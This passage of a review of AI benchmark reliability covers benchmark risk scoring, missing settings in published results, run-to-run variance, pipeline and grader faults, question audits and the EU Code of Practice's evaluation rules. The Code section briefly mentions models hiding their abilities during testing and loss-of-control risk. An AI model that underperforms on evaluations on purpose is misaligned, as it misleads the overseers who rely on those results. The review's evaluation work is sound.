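| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 |

The benchmarks differ most in longevity, where only AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private scored above 28. Much of this difference comes from secrecy, as the two versions of ARC-AGI show. The private version scores 52 for longevity and the public version 9, although they have the same scores for comprehensiveness and consistency and similar ones for correctness and intelligibility.

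McGregor and colleagues don't blame the low scores on carelessness. Most of these benchmarks came from academics, and academic conferences encourage them to publish their data so that others can repeat the work. The two exceptions had strong reasons to keep their questions secret. ARC-AGI-Private was the basis of a series of competitions, which would be pointless if entrants could see the questions. AILuminate is supposed to help businesses choose reliable systems, which it couldn't do if every developer had already learned to pass it.

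It is less clear whether a high longevity score predicts a long useful life. McGregor and colleagues checked how quickly models improved on seven older benchmarks. Progress was slowest on ARC-AGI-Private, as they expected, but they say that seven benchmarks are far too few to support a conclusion. Although ARC-AGI-Private was kept secret, entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations on it over four years of competitions, and its creators think that systems became fitted to it.

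McGregor and colleagues also compared their ratings with BetterBench's and found no significant relation. For example, GPQA scored twice as high as MMLU in BetterBench, but across the five BenchRisk dimensions GPQA averages 43 and MMLU 40, and MMLU does slightly better on longevity. BetterBench covered only 24 benchmarks, so the two sets of ratings share at most 24. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and a weaker one could easily go undetected.

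Still, there are good reasons to expect the ratings to differ. Publishing the test data earns points in BetterBench and loses them in BenchRisk. BetterBench also doesn't assume that developers will try to cheat or that users will skip the documentation. That is reasonable for the researcher who compares two versions of Wren, since she would only mislead herself by cheating and can read the technical paper. A customer choosing between Wren and a rival product depends on scores that both companies want to be high, and may see only a chart. Of the 26 benchmarks, only AILuminate earned points for studying with potential users how best to present its results.

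A benchmark can therefore have a low BenchRisk score and still be good for research. BBQ scores 0 for longevity, but a researcher who wants to see exactly which questions a model gets wrong can learn more from BBQ than from a test whose questions are secret. McGregor and colleagues say secrecy can slow scientific progress, and recommend their mitigations only for benchmarks meant to inform real-world decisions.

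Developers can sometimes improve a benchmark's quality score by claiming to measure less. Nearly all the benchmarks were weak on comprehensiveness, and the developers of 16 had done nothing about the risk of defining the task more broadly than their benchmark could cover. A test of 500 Python exercises covers very little of "programming ability" but a fair amount of "short Python exercises". The narrower description takes no extra work and is more useful to a buyer, though it attracts less attention.

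### How far to trust the BenchRisk scores

The numbers in BenchRisk are expert judgements. Nobody has measured whether restricting access makes repeated testing 70% less likely to mislead users, and a different panel might have chosen 40%. The ranking of the benchmarks could change with the weights, especially in the middle, where many averages are within a few points of one another.

Reviewers also disagree about which mitigations a benchmark has adopted. Five of McGregor's colleagues separately scored BBQ on all 196 mitigations. They were unanimous on 117, one person dissented on 33, and they split three to two on the other 46. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for chance, was 0.53, usually considered moderate agreement. Agreement on other benchmarks could be higher or lower. For the published scores, a second reviewer checked the first one's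 work, and the two discussed their differences until they agreed.

AILuminate's top score needs particular caution because some of BenchRisk's authors also worked on AILuminate. BenchRisk began as a list of problems found while building an earlier MLCommons safety benchmark, version 0.5, and grew as people tried to fix those problems in AILuminate. AILuminate's developers were therefore working on many of the listed problems before anyone used the list to grade other benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably favours the benchmarks they examined early. They did not simply reward their own work, since version 0.5 averaged only 41, but AILuminate's lead would be more convincing if people with no connection to it had written the list.

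McGregor and colleagues want benchmark developers to score themselves in future, and they won't ask for evidence. Developers know things that outsiders can't see, such as whether they have shared test questions with a paying partner. The researchers argue that readers of a research paper also have to take the developers' word. That's true, but a company choosing a benchmark for a release decision might reasonably want someone to check the scores.

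BenchRisk also gives each failure the same severity whatever the decision. Longevity matters little to a company that commissions a new secret test of Wren and uses it once, but it matters a lot to a regulator who plans to use one test for five years. Each could focus more on the dimensions that matter for its decision than on the average.

### What published results leave out

Even a good benchmark can produce a result that nobody can interpret. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each came with the few settings needed to repeat it. For ordinary tests, these were the temperature and maximum answer length. When repeated reports of the same model, benchmark and metric were counted together, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one required setting.

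Developers' own reports were the least complete. The collection had results from both the developer and an outside group for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outside groups had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers 0.0%.

Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Among the rest, 7.2% had results that differed by more than 5% between parties. In a narrower set of 181 comparisons, where different organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9% differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues used the same threshold for every benchmark and did not allow for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance, particularly on small tests.

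Documentation was also thin. Of the 28 items that Reuel and colleagues looked for, the median benchmark had information for only about three (10.7%). This figure probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented, because much of the information came from a separate database of benchmark descriptions, which had matching entries for only 211 of the 635. A benchmark could count as undocumented even if its original paper explained its purpose and limitations.

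Published results can also be out of date before anyone reads them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested AI in medicine, law, education, coding, science and other fields. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. In the median paper, that model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

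The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Most papers don't give the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers reported the date far more often than coding researchers.

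Many papers also didn't report how hard the researchers had tried to get good answers. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before replying, but only 21.2% of the full papers on such models reported whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A doctor might read that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" when the study had tested a small, cheap model without reasoning or web search.

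How much this matters depends on how the results are used. An old model may be fine for a researcher comparing two prompts, but it is a poor guide for a regulator who wants to know what today's systems can do. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the findings of these papers could still be right. They checked whether papers with negative conclusions had used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference.

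### The limits of reading documents

None of these reviews can establish that a benchmark works, because their scores reflect how the developer describes it. A developer may have checked every answer carefully without mentioning it, or may describe a thorough check that missed hundreds of errors. Finding wrong answers requires examining the questions themselves, as *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* did for 168 benchmarks, or running the tests again.

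It is also unknown whether people who choose highly rated benchmarks make better decisions. A study could follow companies that relied on different benchmarks and record how often their products failed in ways the tests should have caught. None of the reviews here did this, and the effect of the benchmarks would be hard to isolate, because careful companies probably choose better benchmarks and also do many other things well. Interviews do give some idea of whether the scores affect decisions.

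### What people do with benchmark scores

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States: eight in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All three groups found benchmarks useful for comparing models. A better score was often enough for the researchers, one of whom said a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People in product and policy wanted to know whether the model was good enough for a particular job, and few thought a benchmark could show that.

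One interviewee, who builds benchmarks for industry, gave the example of several models that score between 70% and 80% on a legal test. A law firm can tell from the scores which model is best, but not whether any of them is safe to rely on or whether it should wait for one that scores 99%. A score of 75% would look rather good if human lawyers scored 60% on the same test. Another interviewee, who was studying medical AI, had found that multiple-choice results did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings.

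Low scores had more influence than high ones. A sharp drop, which one research engineer called a "hammer blow", could delay a release or end a project, but a high score did not guarantee approval. This makes sense if the benchmark is easier than the real job, because a poor result can then be reason enough to stop a release even though a good result is too weak to justify one. The executives have good reason to hold back an update that makes Wren much worse at simple customer-service questions, but if the update makes Wren better at them, they still don't know how it will handle harder ones.

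One software developer thought benchmarks had even less power than this, saying he had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of one. But Hardy and colleagues labelled ten passages in the interview transcripts in which a benchmark result led directly to a decision, 14 in which it influenced one and only two in which it had no influence. These are counts of passages, not people, so one interviewee could account for several. Interviewees may also have wanted to sound more sceptical of benchmarks than they are in practice. The interviews date from September 2024, when models were far less capable.

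Newer interviews suggest that the divide remains, at least for safety. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. The industry developers did not use published benchmarks for their own companies' safety evaluations, relying instead on red-teaming, product usage records and user feedback. Several didn't know whether anyone was using the benchmarks they had published. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never found out whether other companies had adopted it.

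One difficulty is that experts disagree about what is safe. One of the five interviewees had built a mental-health benchmark and found that even psychiatric clinicians struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. He organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of marking to help them agree. Others thought some disagreement was genuine, since an answer that offends people in one culture may be harmless in another. If so, keeping only the questions on which everyone agrees will make a benchmark more consistent but leave out many of the hard cases a company has to decide. Li and colleagues' five interviews are too few to show how common these views are.

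Surveys of companies that build AI products also found little formal testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies connected to a startup accelerator. Only three had structured test sets that ran automatically, nine relied on a small set of examples checked by hand, and seven had no explicit criteria. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and found that 75% of the teams in its case studies used no benchmark. Those teams compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored performance. Five teams had built their own benchmarks, mostly from existing material such as support tickets. These benchmarks suited the teams' products well but were hard for others to reuse.

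Lack of time and money is only one reason for this. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of existing language models. Many tried some prompts and judged the answers by feel, which they called a "vibe check". Some had collected proper test results but didn't know what to do with them. If a company's chatbot gives an employee the wrong holiday allowance, the fault may lie in its instructions, the document search or the model itself, and the team can't tell from a score of 82% which one to fix.

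van der Maden and colleagues see vibe checks as a sensible response to unpredictable systems, and think researchers should help teams do them more systematically rather than try to replace them. That seems right for a team deciding what to fix next, since an experienced developer may notice problems that no existing test covers. An outside auditor, though, can't check a developer's impression unless someone has written down which prompts they tried, what the model answered and why they thought it was good enough.

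## Experiments that re-run benchmarks

Researchers can use checklists such as BetterBench and BenchRisk to rate a benchmark from its documentation. They can also rerun the benchmark after changing one thing, such as the settings, the questions or the grader, to see whether the scores change, though scores can differ even in an exact repeat.

### Repeating the same test

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to fix a piece of software, and two attempts at the same problem can soon diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three models, each with two scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools). Most papers report a single run, but the same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate this variation.

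The researcher whose new training method raised Wren's score from 61% to 64% might therefore see the gain disappear if she ran the test again. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), she would need about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

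Some tests are much steadier. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, includes five runs of one agent on 50 tasks. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in every run and six in none, so results varied on only two. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, the overall score varied little across five runs, with a mean of 67.3 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet on 16 of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. That variation matters to a customer who needs one particular job done, though a researcher who needs only the overall score can ignore it.

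### Average accuracy and consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of variation separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, calculate the task's success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The result is 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task.

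Suppose one version of Wren always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and another has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. On a task picked at random, the first version has an 80% chance of succeeding five times in a row and the second about 33%. The company can warn customers about the 20 tasks the first version can't do, but it can't give a similar warning about the second because any task might fail.

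Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the models how confident they were in their work.

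Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to such changes and well-judged confidence, rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well but handled reworded requests less well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

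These results matter most for release decisions. Rabanser and colleagues think agents that act more independently should have to be more reliable. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can catch an erratic coding assistant's mistakes, but nobody is there to catch the mistakes of an agent that issues refunds unattended. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

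The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and other scaffolds might give different results. It also uses only five runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on the consistency measure, not 0, because the results of five runs are often lopsided by chance.

### Changing the pipeline

A benchmark score depends on a series of steps called a pipeline. A script sends each question in a certain format, limits the length of the reply, picks out the answer, marks it and averages the marks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined every step for eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They ran 10 models, four of them specialised in cybersecurity, through each benchmark's original pipeline. They then repeated the tests with a standard pipeline that kept the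 questions and answer keys but applied the same rules to all eight benchmarks wherever possible.

They found 15 kinds of fault, and at least two in every benchmark. SecEval, for example, allowed only five tokens for an answer. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed, and the script looked for answer letters in the error messages. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% this way and 81.4% when the limit was raised to 16 tokens.

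Faults could also inflate a score. In one part of the benchmark CTI-Bench, the script could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct and the script left out the other 998, so the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given 0.2%. The standard pipeline gave 70.9%.

These cases are extreme. Changing the rule for picking out answers changed the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median change was only 1.3 points. The largest errors tended to occur when a model formatted its answer in a way the script was not written to handle.

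Even so, the rankings changed a great deal. Nine of the 10 models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues compared the original and standard rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The correlation was −0.47 on a 100-question part of MMLU, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the large moves were nearly always in the same direction, so an unlucky choice of questions does not explain them.

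The standard ranking isn't necessarily the right one. Berriche and colleagues had to choose among several defensible scoring rules, and they used a language model to read the answers. They also chose not to count formatting mistakes, because none of the eight benchmarks was meant to test formatting. A company that feeds Wren's answers straight into other software might want to count them.

A researcher can compare two versions of Wren fairly safely by running both through one pipeline, unless the new training changes how Wren formats its answers. Customers take a much larger risk if they use these benchmarks to choose a security model. For a release decision, the false low scores are more dangerous, because executives might take a score of 0.3% as evidence that a model knows almost nothing about hacking. An auditor would have trouble repeating the test to check the score, because the documentation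 was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings that Berriche and colleagues looked for.

### Checking the questions

Even a perfect pipeline can't make up for a faulty question. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* covers benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model announcements, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. It also covers benchmarks from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 read 34,285 tasks together with their answer keys and marking code.

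The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. A fault is major if even an expert could not tell from the instructions what would pass, or if the marking is wrong. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, the model must make a simulated computer accept keyboard input from other programs. The marking code checks for the connection at a single file path that is not given in the instructions. A question from MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, shows a fresco by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was made for. He painted it for a convent, but the answer key gives "royal palace".

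Faults were rarest in mathematics (13.2% of tasks had a major one) and coding (14.1%), and most common in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). In mathematics most of them were unclear instructions. In safety about half were problems with marking, such as unreliable automatic graders. This is a problem for release decisions, which rely heavily on safety tests. However, the safety figure includes BenchRisk and BenchmarkCards, which rate or describe benchmarks and do not test models. The agent reported major faults in 26 of 27 BenchRisk items and 197 of 200 BenchmarkCards items. Without those two, the safety share would be 38.7%.

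The automatic auditor makes mistakes. People who reviewed 56 of its major findings on 12 leading benchmarks fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The auditor also misses faults. Using the task files alone, it found major faults in 21 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and minor ones in another 36, fewer than OpenAI's engineers had found in their partial review. It finds more when it can also read records of agents attempting the tasks.

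Another way to find bad questions is to look at which models get them right. If weak models pass a question more often than strong ones, it is probably flawed. Testers measure this with item discrimination, the correlation between success on one question and the score on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates it for 567 MMLU questions, using results from 66 models. One question had a discrimination of 0.84, while others had values near zero or negative.

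The same paper examines a test of simple deduction. Its questions give facts such as "Sheep are afraid of mice" and "Jessica is a sheep", then ask what Jessica is afraid of. The researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to answer correctly. The correct answer was "sheep" for all 240 questions in one group and "wolf" for 326 of 329 in another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name, which has little to do with deduction.

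Nobody can find such patterns from a single overall score. The paper therefore calls for evaluators to publish each question, the model's response, the test conditions and the mark by default. It introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million such responses from 444 models. To limit contamination, the researchers suggest delaying publication or giving access only to verified users. Verified access seems better suited to release tests, since an auditor could check the marking while the questions stay secret.

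### From these questions to others like them

Even if every question in a test is sound, a model's accuracy on those questions may differ from its accuracy on all the similar questions the test could have included. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published as NIST AI 800-3.

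Suppose Wren correctly answers 158 of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 79.8%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain because the 198 questions are only a sample. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points either way.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators rarely use. In a simple version, as in item response theory, a model's chance p of answering correctly depends on its ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

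log[p/(1 − p)] = θ − b.

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread from the answers of all the AI models. The analyst then averages p over the whole curve, not just the questions in the test. If θ is 1.4 and the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the model has about an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty but a generalized accuracy of about 70%. The average is lower because very hard questions lower the chance of success more than very easy ones can raise it.

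Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. According to NIST's *New Report*, the mixed model gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower margins of error. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, meaning that one had done better on the benchmark's questions but there was too little evidence that it would do better on others.

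The method also separates differences in difficulty between questions from variation in a model's repeated answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. Their repeated answers were more consistent on the table task, but its questions differed more in difficulty.

A researcher who wants to say that one training method is better in general needs generalized accuracy. An auditor who repeats January's questions in June can use benchmark accuracy, which has a smaller margin of error. Neither is enough for executives deciding on a release, because even generalized accuracy only covers questions similar to those in the test, and attackers look for different ones. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution, though the method gives analysts some ways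 to check them.

### Checking the grader

Many evaluations use a language model to grade the answers. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an Italian consulting firm uses to help clients decide whether to release a new version of a chatbot. The chatbots answer questions using a company's documents, and the grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how faithful it is to those documents. The clients' data is private, so the researchers tested two graders, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano, on a public collection. Both graded the same 1,200 answers, 100 from each of 12 datasets.

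Zeloni and colleagues compared the graders by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect grader has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. GPT-4o reached 0.783 and GPT-4.1-nano 0.603, so in 100 such pairs, GPT-4o would put about 78 in the right order and GPT-4.1-nano about 60.

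Nothing in the cheaper grader's output revealed the problem, because its replies were always in the correct format and its explanations sounded plausible. GPT-4o's performance also varied, with an AUROC of 0.883 on one dataset but only 0.620 on legal contracts, so a company that had checked it on one kind of document could not assume it would work on another.

Both graders are now old models, and newer ones may do better. The correct labels also came from other language models, which the collection's creators had calibrated against human judgements. Still, a company can only find out how good its grader is by comparing the grader's marks with trusted ones. Zeloni and colleagues want at least 100 examples labelled by people before a grader can affect a serious decision, and a new check whenever the grader changes. Rechecking also matters for monitoring, since a new grader could make an unchanged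 product appear to get worse.

A small test can lead to the wrong release decision even when the grading is good. Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions whose true pass rate was five points lower than the old version's. Under a simple rule, a new version was released if its measured pass rate was no more than three points below the old version's. With 200 test cases, this rule released the worse version 29.3% of the time. A stricter rule, based on the estimated probability of a real decline, lowered this to 22.2%, but it also held back 23.8% of versions that were no worse. The simulation left out grading errors, so real decisions could be less reliable.

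### Faults that leave the ranking intact

A fault that affects every model equally cancels out in comparisons between models, but not when executives compare one model's score with a fixed limit.

When researchers removed every task in SWE-bench Verified that the automatic audit had found to have a major or minor fault, the same three systems stayed at the top of the public ranking, but the leader's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. A researcher who wanted to know which system was best would have had the right answer from the original scores. But if a company had promised extra safeguards for any system that could solve 85% of real software problems, the faulty tasks would have hidden that the leader had passed the limit. Some of the increase may come from removing tasks that were hard as well as faulty. When the researchers removed only the tasks with major faults, the leader scored 84.1%.

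The ranking was less stable lower down. Removing all the faulty tasks moved one system up eight places and another down eight. The systems in the middle have similar scores, so a fault that affects them even slightly differently can change their order.

Chance variation can have a similar effect. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, compares eight agents over three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last each time, but the winner's score ranged from 32.7% to 40.2%. One round was enough to identify the winner, but not to establish whether it could pass a threshold of, say, 35%.

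Graders can also rank models correctly but get their scores wrong. Suppose the old version of Wren gives dangerous answers to 4% of test requests and the new version to 2%, but the grader detects only half of each version's dangerous answers, so the measured rates are 2% and 1%. The researcher correctly concludes that the new version is safer, but executives with a limit of 1.5% wrongly conclude that it is safe enough.

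Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe failures are. An agent that sometimes uses the wrong date format can have the same score as one that sometimes deletes a customer's records. Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could mask a rare disaster.

A six-point error could also change Wren's rank without affecting the release decision, if Wren scores around 79% and the company's limit is 50%. How accurate a release test must be depends partly on how close the model's score is to the limit.

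### When the audit is faulty

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for faults in their own checks of five safety benchmarks. Their audit makes small changes to each question. Some changes, such as a new format, should not affect the answer, while changes to the meaning usually should. If the score doesn't follow this pattern, the benchmark may not measure what people think it does. Using two small open models and 200 questions per benchmark, they found five kinds of failure in the audit.

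In the first, the researchers had updated one program but not another, so on two benchmarks every question that should have had new answer labels reached the model unchanged. The audit would therefore have made the benchmarks appear very stable.

The second was a failure to parse answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the script could parse only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong. Changing the format could therefore change the score just by making replies easier or harder to parse.

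The third was incorrect scoring. One model chose the stereotyped sentence almost every time on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, but its score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness because the script treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer. Another scoring fault appeared while the researchers were fixing an earlier one, and they noticed it only by examining the detailed outputs.

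The fourth concerned the margin of error. The audit compares each question with its altered version, but the old code resampled the originals and the altered versions separately, as if they were unrelated. This made the margins unreliable.

The fifth was the mistaken assumption, in most of the audit, that a good model would change its answer when the meaning changed. Some of the changes in BBQ, another test of bias, swap one social group for another, and a fair model should give the same answer. An unchanged answer could therefore mean that the model was fair or that the test was broken.

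Li and colleagues then applied six checks to the 10 combinations of model and benchmark. No combination passed all six, but none could have, because the researchers had not fully implemented two of the checks. The result is therefore not evidence of how many safety benchmarks are valid. The study also covers only two models in a single case study, so it can't show how common these failures are elsewhere.

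Other teams have reported similar mistakes in their own work. Zeloni and colleagues caught a bug that limited how many documents reached the grader, and had to abandon their first full test because some cases shared an identifier. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting an error in the consistency calculation in an earlier version of their paper.

These faults threaten audits of deployed systems most directly, because customers and regulators may see only the final numbers. Li and colleagues want anyone who offers such an audit as evidence to publish a log of the faults found during it. For each fault, the log would include the misleading result, the repair and how much the repair changed the result.

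## Official guidance on how rigorous an evaluation must be

Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of their own mistakes, but this is voluntary. Governments now require some developers of the most capable models to test them and report the results, and several official bodies have published advice on how to test well. Only a few of these documents are law, and the parts about rigour contain very few numbers.

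### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's binding AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks". These are serious harms that could spread widely, such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold determines which companies must test their models, but it doesn't specify how rigorous the tests must be.

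It may also become too broad. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet the legal duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. Signing makes compliance easier to show but doesn't prove it conclusively.

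### Lighter-touch and full evaluations

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets different standards for different stages of a model's life. Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout, including during development. These can be simple automated tests, and they don't have to meet the requirements in Appendix 3, which covers rigour.

Each company chooses the trigger points for its lighter tests and justifies them in its safety framework. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. Wren's company might run a short hacking benchmark every month and again whenever training compute doubles. The Code doesn't set a fixed interval, so another company could test half as often and still comply if it justified that well.

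In the full process, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before the model goes on the market, and again if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include new tools, further training, a serious incident or a better method of testing. When it repeats the process, it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate.

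If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Connecting Wren to web search could therefore require another full assessment if the search tool undermines the earlier case for Wren's safety. For its most capable models, a company must send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

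How rigorous an evaluation must be depends partly on its use, but mainly on the stage the model has reached. The researcher comparing two early versions of Wren can use almost any test, while the executives need evidence that meets the requirements in Appendix 3.

### What Appendix 3 requires

A full evaluation must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code's glossary gives examples of how a company might demonstrate each one. For internal validity, it could use large enough samples, keep test questions out of the training data, repeat the test under different conditions and read the model's outputs in detail. For external validity, it could document how the test environment differs from the real world.

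None of these examples includes a number. If Wren refuses all 1,000 malware requests, the Code does not specify whether 1,000 requests were enough or whether a failure rate of up to 0.3% would be acceptable, so the company has to justify both the sample size and the failure rate.

According to the glossary, a company can show that its results are reproducible by having an independent group repeat the test, or by securely giving the AI Office the data, code and methods. This eases the conflict between secret and public tests, because questions about weapons can stay secret as long as someone outside the company can check the result.

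The rules on elicitation are stricter than those for a typical research benchmark. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what the model can do and reduce the risk that it hides its abilities. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about. If criminals could plausibly give Wren hacking tools and run it for days, testing it with a single prompt and no tools is inadequate. Testers must also match how the company expects customers to use the model, including any software it will be connected to.

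How much a company needs to test its safeguards depends on how much the release decision relies on them. Suppose the executives want to release Wren because it lacks the knowledge to help with a serious attack. The tests of its abilities then matter most, and the filters need less scrutiny. If Wren has that knowledge and only the filters prevent misuse, the company has to test the filters much more thoroughly, including against people trying to get around them.

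Under Appendix 3, testers also need relevant expertise, enough computing power to repeat tests, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They also need engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could make the model look less capable than it is. This support would help catch faults like SecEval's limit on answer length. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, one of its few concrete figures.

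The company's report to the AI Office must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will usually miss a rare fault. If 1% of the items have a visible fault, the chance that at least one appears among the five is about 5%, compared with about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵) if a quarter do. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it probably should when a decision depends on rare failures.

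### Outside evaluators

Companies must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators can't depend on the company financially or operationally, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. If the company starts looking early and, for example, holds a public call for 20 business days, but still can't find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without them. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

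A model is also exempt if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and have no other reason to think it is riskier.

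This is like the researcher's comparison of two versions of Wren, but more is at stake. Even with 1,000 items for each model, two equal scores could hide a real gain of three points. A saturated benchmark could hide a much larger gain. Samwald and colleagues require companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but don't say how wide. Goodhart's law is also a concern, because here the company benefits from a low score.

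### Who sets the limit?

Companies must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The tiers must be based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the company has decided in advance what would count as more dangerous.

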